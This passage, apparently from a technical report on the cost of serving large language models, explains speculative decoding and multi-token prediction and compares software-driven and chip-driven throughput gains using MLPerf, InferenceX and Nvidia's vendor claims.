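Public software has since come close to DeepSeek's throughput. vLLM's developers report 2,200 tokens a second per GPU for DeepSeek models, using wide expert parallelism on a cluster of H200s at the cloud company CoreWeave, connected by InfiniBand, a fast network between servers. DeepSeek's figure works out to 1,850 per H800. But an H200 has about 1.4 times the memory bandwidth of an H800, so DeepSeek may still have been ahead relative to its hardware. The comparison is loose because context lengths and speeds per user could differ.

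Other operators have to use less suitable chips. LMSYS (2025), the organization behind SGLang, describes the large clusters of Nvidia H20 chips run by the Chinese company Ant Group. The H20 has 1.2 times the memory bandwidth of an H800 but only 15% of its 8-bit arithmetic speed. The H20 is well suited to decode, but one chip would need at least 3.9 seconds to process the 8,192-token prompt of the worked example, compared with 0.6 seconds on an H800. If the same chip handled both prompt processing and decode, a single prompt could delay every other request on it by almost four seconds.

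Weak arithmetic also limits what batching can save. Without caches, a dense 8-bit model reaches the arithmetic limit at about 295 requests on an H800 and 37 on an H20. Beyond that point, each added request lengthens the pass in proportion to the output it adds. At least some of the serving techniques that made DeepSeek's H800s cheap to run must therefore save less on H20s.

LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026) returns to the H20 with a much newer model and concludes that no single configuration can serve every kind of traffic well. Long prompts need fast prefill, interactive users need short gaps between tokens, and heavy traffic needs memory for caches. It proposes running the same model in several setups, each tuned to one kind of request and the speed its users expect.

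## When does speculative decoding lower the cost of a token?

Speculative decoding spreads each reading of a model's weights over several tokens of the same answer, whereas batching spreads it over many users. A small, fast draft model guesses the next few tokens, and the main model checks them all in one pass. *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2022) reports a speedup of 2 to 3 times for an 11-billion-parameter Google model. *Accelerating Large Language Model Decoding with Speculative Sampling* (Chen, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2023) reports 2 to 2.5 times for DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla.

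As in prefill, the main model computes its own probabilities for all the guessed positions and the one after them while reading its weights only once.

### The acceptance rule

One round works like this:

1. The draft model writes k tokens, one at a time. Call the probability it gave to each one q.
2. The main model reads all k tokens in a single pass and computes its own probability, p, for each.
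3. Going from left to right, the system keeps a token if p is at least as large as q. Otherwise it keeps the token with probability p ÷ q.
4. At the first rejection, it discards the rest of the draft. It subtracts the draft model's probabilities from the main model's, sets negative results to zero, rescales the rest to add up to 1, and draws a replacement token from them.
5. If it keeps all k tokens, it draws one more from the main model's probabilities for the next position.

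Suppose the draft model gives "cat" a probability of 60%, "dog" 30% and "fox" 10%, while the main model gives them 40%, 40% and 20%. The draft model proposes "cat" 60% of the time, and the system keeps it in two-thirds of those cases, or 40% overall. It always keeps "dog" and "fox" when the draft model proposes them. When it rejects "cat", which happens 20% of the time overall, it picks "dog" or "fox" with equal chances, because the main model gives each a probability 10 points higher than the draft model does. "Dog" therefore ends up at 40% and "fox" at 20%, the same as if the main model had worked alone.

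A bad draft model can therefore waste time, but it can't change the distribution of answers. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) report in *Speculative Decoding* that answers still changed slightly when they turned the method on. Answers also changed when they altered only the batch size, which suggests that rounding in the GPU's arithmetic was the cause. Some engines accept more tokens than the rule allows and so lose the guarantee of an unchanged distribution. Patel and colleagues list this among the shortcuts that can reduce accuracy unnoticed.

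### How many tokens does a pass yield?

In the example, the system keeps 80% of the draft model's proposals. If every drafted token has the same chance a of passing, regardless of the others, then

*average tokens per pass = (1 − a^(k+1)) ÷ (1 − a)*

This is the sum 1 + a + a² + … + a^k, since a drafted token counts only if all the earlier ones passed too. For a = 0.8 and k = 4, it comes to 3.36 tokens. The time spent drafting reduces the gain:

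*speedup = average tokens per pass ÷ (1 + k × c)*

where c is the time for one draft token as a fraction of a main pass. If c is 5%, four draft tokens add 20%, and decode becomes 2.8 times as fast. Doubling the draft to eight tokens raises this only to 3.1, because the later tokens rarely survive.

The formula assumes that checking five tokens takes no longer than generating one. But the main model does the arithmetic for five tokens to produce 3.36, which is about 49% more arithmetic per token than in ordinary decode. In exchange, it reads its weights and cache only once per 3.36 tokens. Whether this saves money depends on whether arithmetic or reading limits the chip's speed.

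### Draft heads, EAGLE-3 and multi-token prediction

A separate draft model often takes more than the 5% of the main model's time per pass assumed in the example. Liu and colleagues paired Llama 3 70B with a 1-billion-parameter draft model, which took 12.5% as long per pass as the main model. For Qwen3-8B, a much smaller main model, the draft model took about 37.5% as long. On school mathematics, the system accepted 81% of the draft tokens for Qwen3-8B and 75% for Llama. With three drafted tokens, the formula gives a speedup of 1.4 for Qwen and 2.0 for Llama. The draft model for Qwen also needs its own KV cache, which raised the cache per token from 144 to 256 KiB and left room for fewer requests.

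Draft heads avoid most of this cost. They are small extra layers that take the main model's internal state as input, so they don't have to process the context from scratch. Medusa uses several heads, each of which predicts the token at one future position. EAGLE uses one extra transformer layer and runs it repeatedly, so each prediction can depend on the one before. In one test of a 33-billion-parameter model, *Unlocking Efficiency in Large Language Model Inference* (2024) reports speedups of 2.2x for Medusa and 2.8x for EAGLE.

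EAGLE-3, from 2025, gives the head information from early, middle and late layers of the main model instead of only the last. Its developers also train the head on its own earlier guesses, because it has to build on such guesses when it drafts. According to *SpecFit* (2026), EAGLE-2 and EAGLE-3 can draft a tree of alternative continuations. The main model checks the whole tree in one pass and keeps the longest branch that matches.

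In multi-token prediction (MTP), developers train the extra layers together with the main model. DeepSeek did this for V3, and NVIDIA's *DeepSeek R1 MTP Implementation and Optimization* notes that the original purpose was to improve training. Operators can reuse the layers to draft tokens without training anything themselves.

The simplest method needs no draft model. It searches the earlier text for the last few tokens and proposes whatever followed them there. This n-gram method works well when an answer repeats its prompt, as in code editing. On editing requests with a lot of overlap, Liu and colleagues found that it gave up to twice the speedup of EAGLE and EAGLE-3.

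### Measured acceptance rates

Acceptance usually falls with each drafted token, although the formula assumes it stays constant. Liu and colleagues measured rates of 92%, 68% and 38% for the first, second and third MTP tokens of GLM-4.5-Air on hard science questions. They suspect the rate falls because the public release includes only the first MTP layer, which was trained mainly to predict one token ahead. At these rates, a pass would yield about 3 tokens, or 2.8 if the later rates count only cases where the earlier drafts were accepted. The measured speedup was 1.3 to 1.8 times.

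"Acceptance rate" can refer to two different quantities. With EAGLE-3 on Qwen3-8B and drafts of three tokens, Liu and colleagues report a rate of 41.5%, the share of all drafted tokens that the system kept. Each pass yielded 2.25 tokens, which corresponds to an a of about 0.62 in the formula. The share is lower than a because it also counts the tokens after a rejected one, which the system always discards.

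Results also vary between requests. On code editing with Llama 3 70B and drafts of up to 20 tokens, the n-gram method averaged between 1.1 and 15 tokens per step, depending on the request. At 1.1, nearly all the work of checking drafts is wasted. EAGLE varied less, from 2.7 to 7.4. These tests ran on vLLM, a production engine, but with benchmark prompts rather than live traffic.

Drafting works less well on input the draft head wasn't designed for, such as images. *MMSpec* (2026) tested models that accept both images and text, and found that text-only methods such as EAGLE-2 gave noticeably smaller speedups, which shrank further in larger batches. A method designed for images kept a speedup of around 2.3 to 2.6 times at every batch size. Unusual text could also reduce the speedup, since a draft head is trained on a limited sample, but this result doesn't measure that.

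### Faster answers and cheaper tokens

The chip in the worked example can process about 290 tokens per pass before arithmetic becomes the limit, if contexts are short enough to ignore the caches. With four drafted tokens, each request adds five tokens to a pass, so 58 requests reach that limit. The table shows the effect of adding more requests, again with a = 0.8 and a draft that takes 20% of the time of an ordinary pass.

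| Requests in the batch | Output compared with ordinary decode |
|---|---|
| 1 to 58 | 2.8 times |
| 100 | 1.8 times |
| 150 | 1.2 times |
| 200 | 0.9 times |
| 290 | 0.65 times |

Past about 180 requests, speculation makes tokens more expensive. The operator can avoid the loss by drafting fewer tokens or none.

With long contexts, however, speculative decoding can in principle keep its full 2.8-fold gain even at the largest batch that fits in memory. When each request has a context of 8,192 tokens, 81 requests fill the memory, and reading it takes 22 milliseconds. The arithmetic for checking five tokens per request takes less time than that, about 14 milliseconds.

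Measured gains shrink sooner than these bounds suggest. Liu and colleagues found that EAGLE's speedup for Llama 3.1 8B on school mathematics fell from 1.73× with one request to 1.21× with 128. Wide trees did worse as the number of requests grew. With Qwen3-8B on the same problems, a tree of 21 tokens gave a larger speedup than a chain of three for a single request (1.85× versus 1.65×), but by 64 requests the tree was slower than ordinary decode on every workload they tried. *AgentSpec* (2026) reports that EAGLE-3 gave a coding agent on Qwen3-8B a speedup of over 2.5× with one request, but slowed it down once the maximum batch size exceeded 32.

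The evidence for reasoning models is mixed. Liu and colleagues measured 1.64 to 1.80 times the throughput with EAGLE-3 and 1.50 to 1.58 times with n-gram drafting, at medium batch sizes chosen so that the cache never ran out of memory. *Reasoning Language Model Inference Serving Unveiled* (2025) found that n-gram drafting shortened running time but significantly reduced throughput.

Speculative decoding can shorten the wait for an answer without lowering the cost of a token. *An Interpretable Latency Model for Speculative Decoding in LLM Serving* (Kong, 2026) estimates batch size from traffic with Little's law: requests in progress = requests arriving per second × seconds each one takes. If ten requests arrive per second and each takes eight seconds, the system handles 80 at once. If speculative decoding halves that time, the system handles 40 at once. Users get their answers sooner, but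 the operator pays the same for the chips unless it can give some of them up or fill them with more requests.

### Extra experts

In a mixture-of-experts model, drafted tokens may need different experts, so checking them means reading more weights. Mixtral sends each token to two of eight experts per layer. According to *Utility-Driven Speculative Decoding for Mixture-of-Experts* (2025), checking seven drafted tokens would multiply the expert data read by about 3.5 if the router chose experts at random. The paper reports that checking them multiplied the cost by about 3 on a mathematics task. Neighboring tokens often share experts, which reduces the extra reading. For Qwen3-30B, which uses 8 of 128 experts, *Why Speculative Decoding Works Better Than Predicted on Sparse MoE Models* (2026) found that checking four tokens loaded 2.4 times as many experts as checking one, compared with 3.6 times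 under random routing.

Larger batches can help speculative decoding in models that use only some of their experts for each token. *Making Every Verified Token Count* (2026) distinguishes batches that use only some of the experts, batches that already use nearly all of them, and batches limited by arithmetic. DeepSeek R1 uses 8 of 256 experts per token. If routing is random, going from one token per request to four multiplies the number of experts read by 3.8 for a single request, by 1.5 for 32 requests and by only 1.02 for 128, because 128 requests use almost every expert even without speculation. For a model like R1, speculation may therefore save the most per pass at medium batch sizes, before arithmetic becomes the limit.

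### From $0.251 to $0.057

Patel and colleagues report that MTP cut the cost of serving DeepSeek R1 with 4-bit weights by a factor of 4.4, from $0.251 to $0.057 per million tokens, counting input and output together.

The operating point is probably about 75 tokens a second per user. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · Speculative decoding* lists costs at several speeds for Nvidia's GB300 racks, with prompts and answers of about 1,000 tokens, and SemiAnalysis has published the same comparison for the GB200. On either system, interpolating between the listed speeds puts both the $0.251 cost without MTP and the $0.057 cost with it at 73 to 76 tokens a second. This is an estimate, because the listed costs are also interpolated and may come from later software.

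The saving depends heavily on that choice of speed. The table adds results from SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro 1.6T · Speculative Decoding*, which uses a newer model and prompts of about 8,000 tokens.

| Model and system | Tokens per second for each user | Cost per million tokens without MTP | With MTP | Gain in throughput |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, GB300 | 59 | $0.094 | $0.048 | 2.0 times |
| R1, GB300 | 98 | $1.14 | $0.077 | 15 times |
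| R1, GB300 | 138 | $3.56 | $0.17 | 21 times |
| R1, GB200 | 57 | $0.080 | $0.046 | 1.8 times |
| R1, GB200 | 97 | $0.94 | $0.073 | 13 times |
| V4 Pro, GB300 | 41 | $0.106 | $0.062 | 1.7 times |
| V4 Pro, GB300 | 60 | $0.567 | $0.074 | 7.7 times |
| V4 Pro, GB300 | 79 | $1.312 | $0.088 | 15 times |

Most of the gain at high speed comes from batching, since no pass here yields 15 or 21 tokens per user. To give each user 98 tokens a second without MTP, the system must finish a pass about every 10 milliseconds, which limits the GB300 to about 113 requests at once. With MTP, each pass yields two or three tokens per user and can take two or three times as long, so the system can serve about 1,650 requests at once. At 59 tokens a second, the system can run a large batch with or without MTP, so only the direct saving from getting more tokens per pass remains.

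In the worked example, at 8,192 tokens of context, ordinary decode can give each user 100 tokens a second only with a batch of seven, at $1.18 per million tokens. With speculation, ignoring the memory that the draft model needs, the chip can run all 81 requests that fit and give each user 125 tokens a second, at $0.08 per million. Speculation therefore cuts the cost by a factor of 14 for an operator who must give each user at least 100 tokens a second. An operator who already ran 81 requests at 45 tokens a second would go from $0.23 to $0.08, a factor of 2.8.

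The largest multiples compare MTP with a service that few operators would choose to run. They may also depend on how much engineers tuned the slower configuration. For ordinary chat and bulk work, a factor of 1.7 to 2 is a better estimate of what MTP saves on these systems. SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5/5.1 · Speculative Decoding* has a similar figure for a different model, 1.8 times the throughput at 42 tokens a second. At still lower speeds, batches are larger and the gain is probably smaller.

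## How much does new software add on unchanged chips?

Developers measured most of the savings in the last two sections by comparing their own technique with another system. A more direct test is to run the same model on the same chip twice, some months apart, using the software available each time. The chip's hourly cost stays the same, and new chips, smaller models and profit margins can't affect the result.

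Two public benchmarks, MLPerf Inference and InferenceX, have run for long enough to allow such comparisons.

### How the two benchmarks work

MLCommons, an industry consortium, publishes a round of MLPerf Inference test results about every six months. Chipmakers, server makers and cloud companies run the tests on their own systems and submit the results for peer review. In the offline scenario, the system has all the requests from the start and only throughput counts. In the server scenario, requests arrive over time, and the system has to keep the wait for the first token and the time per token after that within set limits.

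An accuracy rule stops companies from gaining speed through careless quantization. On DeepSeek R1, a system must achieve at least 99% of the 16-bit model's score on 4,388 questions, according to NVIDIA's *数据中心深度学习的推理性能*, a Chinese-language page of benchmark results. Everyone in the closed division must run the same model, while the open division allows changes to it.

Companies choose which tests to enter. Kim reports in *Nvidia Wins MLPerf AI Inference Benchmarks While Google Is a No-Show Again* that in MLPerf version 6.0, from April 2026, AMD submitted no result for DeepSeek R1 and Google left out its current chip. These omissions matter less when comparing one company's chip with itself under different software, but they mean the R1 results are all Nvidia's.

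SemiAnalysis runs InferenceX itself and repeats the tests as new software comes out. It measures throughput over a range of speeds per user, whereas MLPerf's server scenario gives one figure at one set of limits. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that Nvidia supplies machines and that engineers from Nvidia and AMD help with tuning. An operator without that help may therefore get less throughput from the same chips.

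The main InferenceX tests use random text of fixed length, such as 8,192 tokens of input and 1,024 of output, with prefix caching switched off, so they would show no gain from an engine that got much better at reusing caches. AgentX, SemiAnalysis' benchmark of recorded coding sessions, does count such improvements. MLCommons has also started MLPerf Endpoints, a suite that covers agents, but the Endpoints results in ServerNews' *Платформа NVIDIA Vera Rubin обошла конкурентов во всех тестах MLPerf Training v6.1* compare chips, not software versions.

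### From 2,907 to 8,064 tokens a second

The largest recent gain is on Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs. The table shows Nvidia's reported tokens per second per GPU in MLPerf version 5.1, from September 2025, and version 6.0.

| Model and scenario | Version 5.1 | Version 6.0 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, server | 2,907 | 8,064 | 2.77 times |
| DeepSeek R1, offline | 5,842 | 9,821 | 1.68 times |
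| Llama 3.1 405B, server | 170 | 259 | 1.52 times |
| Llama 3.1 405B, offline | 224 | 271 | 1.21 times |

NVIDIA attributes the gain to faster kernels, kernel fusion and better balancing of prompts across GPUs. Speculative decoding probably did not contribute, because MLCommons (2026) mentions allowing it on R1 only in a new interactive scenario with stricter speed requirements.

The 2.77-fold server gain combines a 1.68-fold gain in offline throughput with a further 1.65-fold gain from losing less throughput to the latency limits. In version 5.1, R1 ran only half as fast in the server scenario as offline, but in version 6.0 it ran 82% as fast. An operator who runs overnight jobs would have seen only the offline gain.

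Nebius, a cloud company, achieved the server result of 8,064. Nvidia's own entry in the same round used four racks with 288 GPUs and produced 1,555,110 tokens a second. That is about 5,400 per GPU, only 1.86 times the earlier figure. Part of the difference may come from connecting four racks, but per GPU, the four-rack offline result was only 12% below the best offline result. Tuning for the latency limits probably explains most of the rest.

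The number of GPUs matters because R1's throughput per GPU depends on how many chips share its experts. The version 5.1 entry used 72 GPUs. NVIDIA says the later entry used the same GB300 NVL72 infrastructure but doesn't say how many GPUs, and companies can enter part of a rack, so it may have used fewer. NVIDIA also cites one entry number for the gain in its text and different ones under its table. Its figures date from the day of publication, and MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results* warns that published results sometimes change or become invalid.

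The offline gain is better supported, because an older version of the rack, the GB200 NVL72, also improved 1.68 times. Its offline throughput rose from 4,024 tokens a second per GPU in version 5.1, by NVIDIA's account, to 6,752 in version 6.0, and both entries used 72 GPUs. The server gain of 2.77 times may well be right, but it depends more on one company's entry.

### One release of SGLang

InferenceX can isolate a single software update. In December 2025, SemiAnalysis replaced version 0.5.5 of the serving engine SGLang with version 0.5.6 and changed nothing else. The test ran DeepSeek R1 with 4-bit weights on B200s, with 8,192 tokens of input and 1,024 of output per request. SemiAnalysis' *SGLang 0.5.6 on B200 DeepSeek R1 FP4* gives the throughput in tokens per second per GPU:

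| Requests at once | Version 0.5.5 | Version 0.5.6 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 508 | 907 | 1.79 times |
| 8 | 903 | 1,437 | 1.59 times |
| 16 | 1,471 | 1,500 | 1.02 times |
| 32 | 2,302 | 3,063 | 1.33 times |
| 64 | 3,323 | 3,419 | 1.03 times |
| 128 | 4,430 | 5,145 | 1.16 times |

SemiAnalysis attributes the gain at four requests to less scheduling and launch overhead in each decode step. But less overhead per step would have shortened the time per token, which stayed at 9.2 milliseconds. With four requests always in progress, 1.79 times the throughput means the old version took 1.79 times as long to complete each request. Both versions take about 9.4 seconds to decode 1,024 tokens, so the old version must have spent at least seven seconds per request on something other than decode.

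Prefill should take well under a second for a prompt of this length, so a stall seems more likely, perhaps from compiling kernels during the test, since the new version also reduced startup overhead. If that's the cause, a service that runs for days would gain much less than the headline figure. The uneven gains in the table also suggest something other than a steady improvement in decode.

At 128 requests, the gain was 16%. Tokens cost less than a fifth as much at that load as at four requests, so the last row is more useful than the first to an operator who sells cheap tokens.

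### Where the gains are small

Other unchanged chips gained little or nothing. Patel and colleagues found that R1, running on Nvidia's serving engine TensorRT-LLM, was no faster on a single server of H200s in February 2026 than in October 2025. They say the software for this older generation of chips was excellent from the first day and already came close to the theoretical peak.

Lambda, a company that rents out GPUs, reports up to 9% more throughput on Llama 3.1 8B between MLPerf versions 5.1 and 6.0, using eight B200s and newer versions of TensorRT-LLM and Nvidia's CUDA software. Software may not account for all of that gain, because the earlier result came from Lenovo, which may have tuned its system differently. In the open division, Lambda changed how a mixture-of-experts model routes tokens, to relieve overloaded experts. This cut the 99th-percentile wait for a first token from 2.9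 seconds to 2.0, but raised throughput by only 3.9%. MLCommons did not verify that result.

IT-Online's *Intel delivers open, scalable AI performance* (2026) reports that Intel's Arc Pro B60, a workstation card, gained up to 18% between the same two rounds.

The table puts these results beside the larger ones. It leaves out the server scenario, where latency limits complicate the comparison.

| Chip | Model and software or test | Period | Gain in throughput |
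|---|---|---|---|
| AMD MI355X | DeepSeek R1, SGLang | Under 2 months | Up to about 2 times |
| B200 | DeepSeek R1, SGLang | 4 months | Up to about 2 times |
| GB300 | DeepSeek R1, MLPerf offline | 6 months | 1.68 times |
| GB200 | DeepSeek R1, MLPerf offline | 6 months | 1.68 times |
| GB300 | Llama 3.1 405B, MLPerf offline | 6 months | 1.21 times |
| Arc Pro B60 | MLPerf, model not named | 6 months | Up to 1.18 times |
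| B200 | Llama 3.1 8B, MLPerf offline | 6 months | Up to 1.09 times |
| H200 | DeepSeek R1, TensorRT-LLM | 4 months | None |

### Do the gains flatten as software matures?

The age of a chip can't alone explain how much new software adds. The GB300 gained much more on R1 than on Llama 3.1 405B, and the B200 doubled its throughput on R1 in some settings but gained at most 9% on Llama 3.1 8B. Age may also matter, because the table would fit a pattern in which early software wastes much of a new chip's capacity and engineers remove that waste within a year or so, leaving little to gain.

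R1 wasn't new either, and it gained nothing on the H200. But running a large mixture-of-experts model across a rack of 72 GPUs was new. Patel and colleagues saw the GB200's maximum throughput on R1 rise by 20% in just over a month, and they suggest that the kernels for wide expert parallelism were maturing. The two Llama models are dense, and engineers had been tuning software for dense models for years.

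Gains also depend on the engine. Patel and colleagues found steady gains from vLLM 0.11.2 to 0.13.0 on both old and new Nvidia chips running GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight OpenAI model. An H200 may therefore be near its limit with one model and engine but have room for gains with another.

On a model that is new to a benchmark, differences in tuning can outweigh a generation of hardware. The vision-language model Qwen3-VL first appeared in MLPerf in version 6.0. Red Hat, a software company, reports that its server result for the model on B200s beat the best one on the newer B300 by 50%. A later round might show a large "software gain" on the B300 only because someone tuned the software properly for that chip.

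Progress can also stall, so an operator can't count on getting a faster system by installing the latest version. When Patel and colleagues wrote, AMD's MI355X still ran GPT-OSS on a modified copy of an old vLLM version because the current official release crashed on it. On the older MI325X, the official release seemed to lack some improvements from AMD's own modified copy.

Testing whether software gains are flattening requires at least three measurements of one setup. MLPerf version 6.1, from September 2026, comes close to providing this for R1. Citing MLCommons, electrikman.ru's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 впервые протестировали в MLPerf Inference 6.1* (2026) reports that the best server result per chip was 5.7 times that of version 5.1, a year earlier. If software on the GB300 supplied a factor of 2.77 in the first half of that year, a factor of about 2.1 remains for the second half. Nvidia's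 next chip, Vera Rubin, debuted in that round, and Nvidia claims it has up to 2.5 times the GB300's throughput on R1. The new chip could therefore account for all of the second-half gain without further software improvements.

That would fit flattening, but other results from the same round don't clearly fit. NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks* claims that software raised performance by up to 1.6 times between versions 6.0 and 6.1, but it doesn't name the model, which may be one that had only just entered the suite. Intel's best reported gain rose from 18% in the earlier interval to 36% in this one, according to Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Inference v6.1*. These figures may come from different models or cards, but they show no sign of slowing. The evidence for flattening looks strong for particular combinations of chip, model and engine, but much weaker for a company's software as a whole.

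### Does the credit belong to software or to the chip?

Later software raised a GB300's offline output from about 5,800 tokens a second to 9,800. This gain depended on the chip's unused capacity as well as the engineers' work. Comparable effort on the H200 produced no gain because that chip had little unused capacity. GB300 buyers paid for the extra capacity at the start but had to wait for software that could use it.

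The choice matters when someone multiplies gains together. By NVIDIA's figures, a GB300 produced 4.7 times as many tokens as an H200 on R1 offline in September 2025, though MLCommons did not verify the H200 result. With the software of April 2026, and assuming no change on the H200, the ratio was 7.8. That is about 4.7 times the software gain of 1.68, so multiplying 7.8 by 1.68 would count the software twice.

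The gains from software catching up with a new chip also don't compound from one generation to the next. Suppose each generation could produce 2.5 times as many tokens as the last, but software at launch reaches only 40% of what the chip can do. The first chip starts at 40 tokens a second and later reaches 100. The second starts at 100 and reaches 250. Software multiplies each chip's output by 2.5 after launch, but output at launch also grows by only 2.5 times per generation. That long-run growth comes from the chips, because each new one starts again with immature software.

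Continuous batching and PagedAttention raised the output that engineers could hope to get from any GPU, so operators kept the advantage when they bought new ones. R1's gains on the GB300 look more like catching up with what the chip could already do, since kernel fusion and load balancing were familiar methods. Some of that work may still carry over to Vera Rubin, so the distinction isn't strict.

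### Why six months don't give a yearly rate

The best result per chip rose by a factor of 5.7 over the year to version 6.1, including the gain from a new generation of chips. Software alone would exceed that, with a yearly gain of 7.7 times, if the best half-year gain, R1's 2.77 times on the server test, were repeated over the next six months.

The half-year was unusual because it started from a baseline that was about as immature as it could be. Version 5.1 was the first round to include either R1 or the GB300. Companies also choose which gains to announce. A phrase such as "up to 1.6 times" refers to the best of many results, and the average may be far lower.

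Longer MLPerf comparisons don't solve the problem because they usually mix hardware with software. AIwire (2025) reports that the median score on Llama 2 70B doubled in the year before version 5.0 and that the best score rose 3.3-fold. But newer systems with support for 4-bit arithmetic contributed to both gains.

An operator's savings depend on how much of its work runs on immature software. An operator might spend half its budget on a setup that improves as much as R1 did offline on the GB300, and half on one that stays the same, as the H200 did. For the same number of tokens, the first half of its bill would fall by 40% and the whole bill by 20% in six months, so each dollar would buy 1.25 times as many tokens. The gain could be smaller in the next six months unless the operator moves to another new model or chip.

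## How much comes from new chips, and do vendors' claims hold up?

Nvidia claims much larger gains from its new chips than have come from software on the same hardware. Its recent generations are Hopper (the H100 and H200), Blackwell (the B200), Blackwell Ultra (the B300) and Rubin. It sells Blackwell chips in servers of eight and in racks, the GB200 NVL72 and GB300 NVL72, that join 72 chips with fast links. The Rubin rack is the Vera Rubin NVL72.

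| Date | Comparison | Claimed gain | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | GB200 rack over H100 | Up to 30 times the throughput | 4 bits against 8 |
| October 2025 | GB200 rack over H200 | 15 times lower cost per token | DeepSeek R1 at about 75 tokens a second per user |
| February 2026 | GB300 rack over Hopper | Up to 50 times the throughput per megawatt, up to 35 times lower cost | Fast responses and long contexts |
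| July 2026 | Rubin rack over GB200 rack | 10 times the throughput per megawatt | R1 at about 150 tokens a second, with GB200 software from 2025 |
| August 2026 | Rubin rack over GB300 rack | Up to 30 times the throughput per megawatt, up to 35 times lower cost | DeepSeek V4 Pro with coding agents, at 160 tokens a second for the throughput claim |
| November 2026 | Rubin rack over GB300 rack | Over 10 times the throughput per kilowatt | Kimi K3 with agents, at 50 tokens a second or more |

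Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, made the 30-fold claim on stage, according to Patel and colleagues. Nvidia published the 15-fold figure. Converge Digest's *NVIDIA* reports the February claim, and the cloud company CoreWeave released the July result. The last two rows come from *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026) and NVIDIA (2026).

Gains per chip, per dollar and per megawatt can differ. For example, a chip that produces four times the tokens at twice the hourly cost and 2.5 times the power gives twice the tokens per dollar and 1.6 times the tokens per megawatt.

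### Hopper against Blackwell

SemiAnalysis ran the main independent test of the Blackwell claims in February 2026, using DeepSeek R1. Patel and colleagues compared Blackwell racks with a strong baseline of H100s that already used disaggregated serving, wide expert parallelism and multi-token prediction. The H100s ran at 8-bit precision, while the racks ran at 4-bit.

| Tokens per second for each user | Gain in throughput per chip | Gain in tokens per dollar |
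|---|---|---|
| 40 | about 15 times | 9.7 times |
| 75 | 55 times | about 36 times |
| 116 | 98 to 100 times | 65 times |

The values marked "about" are estimates. At 116 tokens a second, the gain was about 100 times per chip but 65 times per dollar, which implies that a chip in a rack costs roughly 1.5 times as much per hour as an H100. The estimates use that ratio for the other rows.

By these figures, the gain passes Huang's claimed 30 times somewhere between 40 and 75 tokens a second. Patel and colleagues conclude that he promised too little. In 2024, SemiAnalysis had criticized his comparison for setting a worst case for Hopper at 8-bit precision against a reasonable case for the GB200 at 4-bit precision.

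But few customers were buying R1 at 116 tokens a second. The typical company selling the 8-bit model on the OpenRouter marketplace served it at about 35. At that speed, with prompts of about 8,000 tokens, Patel and colleagues got the cheapest tokens from B200s in ordinary eight-chip servers with multi-token prediction rather than from the racks.

The 15-fold claim is also based on SemiAnalysis data. At about 75 tokens a second, NVIDIA puts the cost of a million tokens at $1.56 on the H200 and just over $0.10 on the GB200 rack. The 36-fold estimate at the same speed is higher partly because it uses the H100 as its baseline, which has less memory and bandwidth than the H200, and partly because Blackwell's software improved between the two estimates. NVIDIA also claims that a $5 million system can generate $75 million in revenue. That would require token prices to hold steady while costs fall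 sharply, which is hard to reconcile with the price records.

Other workloads gain less. In MLPerf's offline scenario, the GB300 was 4.7 to 7.8 times as fast as the H200 on R1, depending on the software. Dense models gain even less. NVIDIA reports that the B200 has a little over 4 times the H200's throughput per chip on Llama 3.3 70B at 50 tokens a second. On Llama 3.1 405B, CoreWeave found that the GB200 was more than twice as fast per chip as an 8-bit H200 entry from an older MLPerf round.

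### Why the ratio grows with speed

A moderate improvement in one specification can produce a very large ratio between two chips if they are compared near the older chip's top speed. For example, the 70 GB model from the first section, with 8,192 tokens of context per request, could run on two chips that each have 180 GB of memory and differ only in how fast they read it. One reads at 3.35 TB/s, like an H100, and the other at 8 TB/s, like a B200.

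| Minimum speed for each user | Requests on the slower chip | Requests on the faster chip | Ratio of total throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 tokens a second | 81 | 81 | 2.4 times |
| 30 tokens a second | 31 | 81 | 3.9 times |
| 40 tokens a second | 10 | 81 | 9 times |
| 46 tokens a second | 2 | 77 | 39 times |
| 50 tokens a second | none | 67 | no limit |

At 46 tokens a second, the slower chip has less than 22 milliseconds for each pass. It spends nearly all of that reading the weights and has time to read the caches of only two requests. The faster chip reads the same weights in under 9 milliseconds and uses the rest of the pass to read caches.

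The faster chip gives 39 times as much to a buyer who needs 46 tokens a second per user, but 2.4 times as much if 18 tokens a second is enough.

### Splitting the hundredfold gain

The February test and the chips' specifications allow a rough division of the gain over the H100:

| Factor | At 40 tokens a second | At 116 tokens a second |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit instead of 8-bit | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Memory bandwidth | 2.4 | 2.4 |
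| Links across the rack | 3 | 1 to 3 |
| Everything else | 1.4 | 9 to 28 |
| *Throughput per chip* | *15* | *100* |
| Higher hourly cost | ÷ 1.5 | ÷ 1.5 |
| *Tokens per dollar* | *9.7* | *65* |

The factor of 1.5 for precision is the estimate from the section on kernels, which compared this test's 4-bit and 8-bit results. The B200 does 8-bit arithmetic about 2.3 times as fast as the H100, but the table has no separate row for this gain. Each step takes as long as the slower of reading memory and doing arithmetic, so multiplying the two gains would count the same saved time twice.

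The factor for links comes from the earlier comparison of the GB200 rack with ordinary B200 servers. The rack led by almost three times at 60 tokens a second, but that lead had nearly vanished by 130, where its tokens cost more than the servers' did. A rack offers about eight times as much link bandwidth per dollar as a group of the newest eight-chip servers. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Research* reports that this bandwidth lets the rack spread R1's experts over 32 chips during decode, while the B200 setup uses only the eight chips within one server.

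The rack's links may not speed up overnight jobs at all. According to NVIDIA's table for MLPerf version 6.0, the GB200 rack produced about 6,750 R1 tokens a second per chip offline, compared with 7,320 for a B200 in an eight-chip server. Different companies tuned the two systems, so the 8% difference means little, but the results show no sign of a threefold advantage for the rack.

"Everything else" includes memory capacity, software and errors in the other rows. At 40 tokens a second it is a factor of only 1.4, so the specifications account for most of the gain. At 116 tokens a second it is the largest factor in the table. No chip specification improved nearly as much, so the H100 was probably close to its top speed at 116, as in the last rows of the two-chip example.

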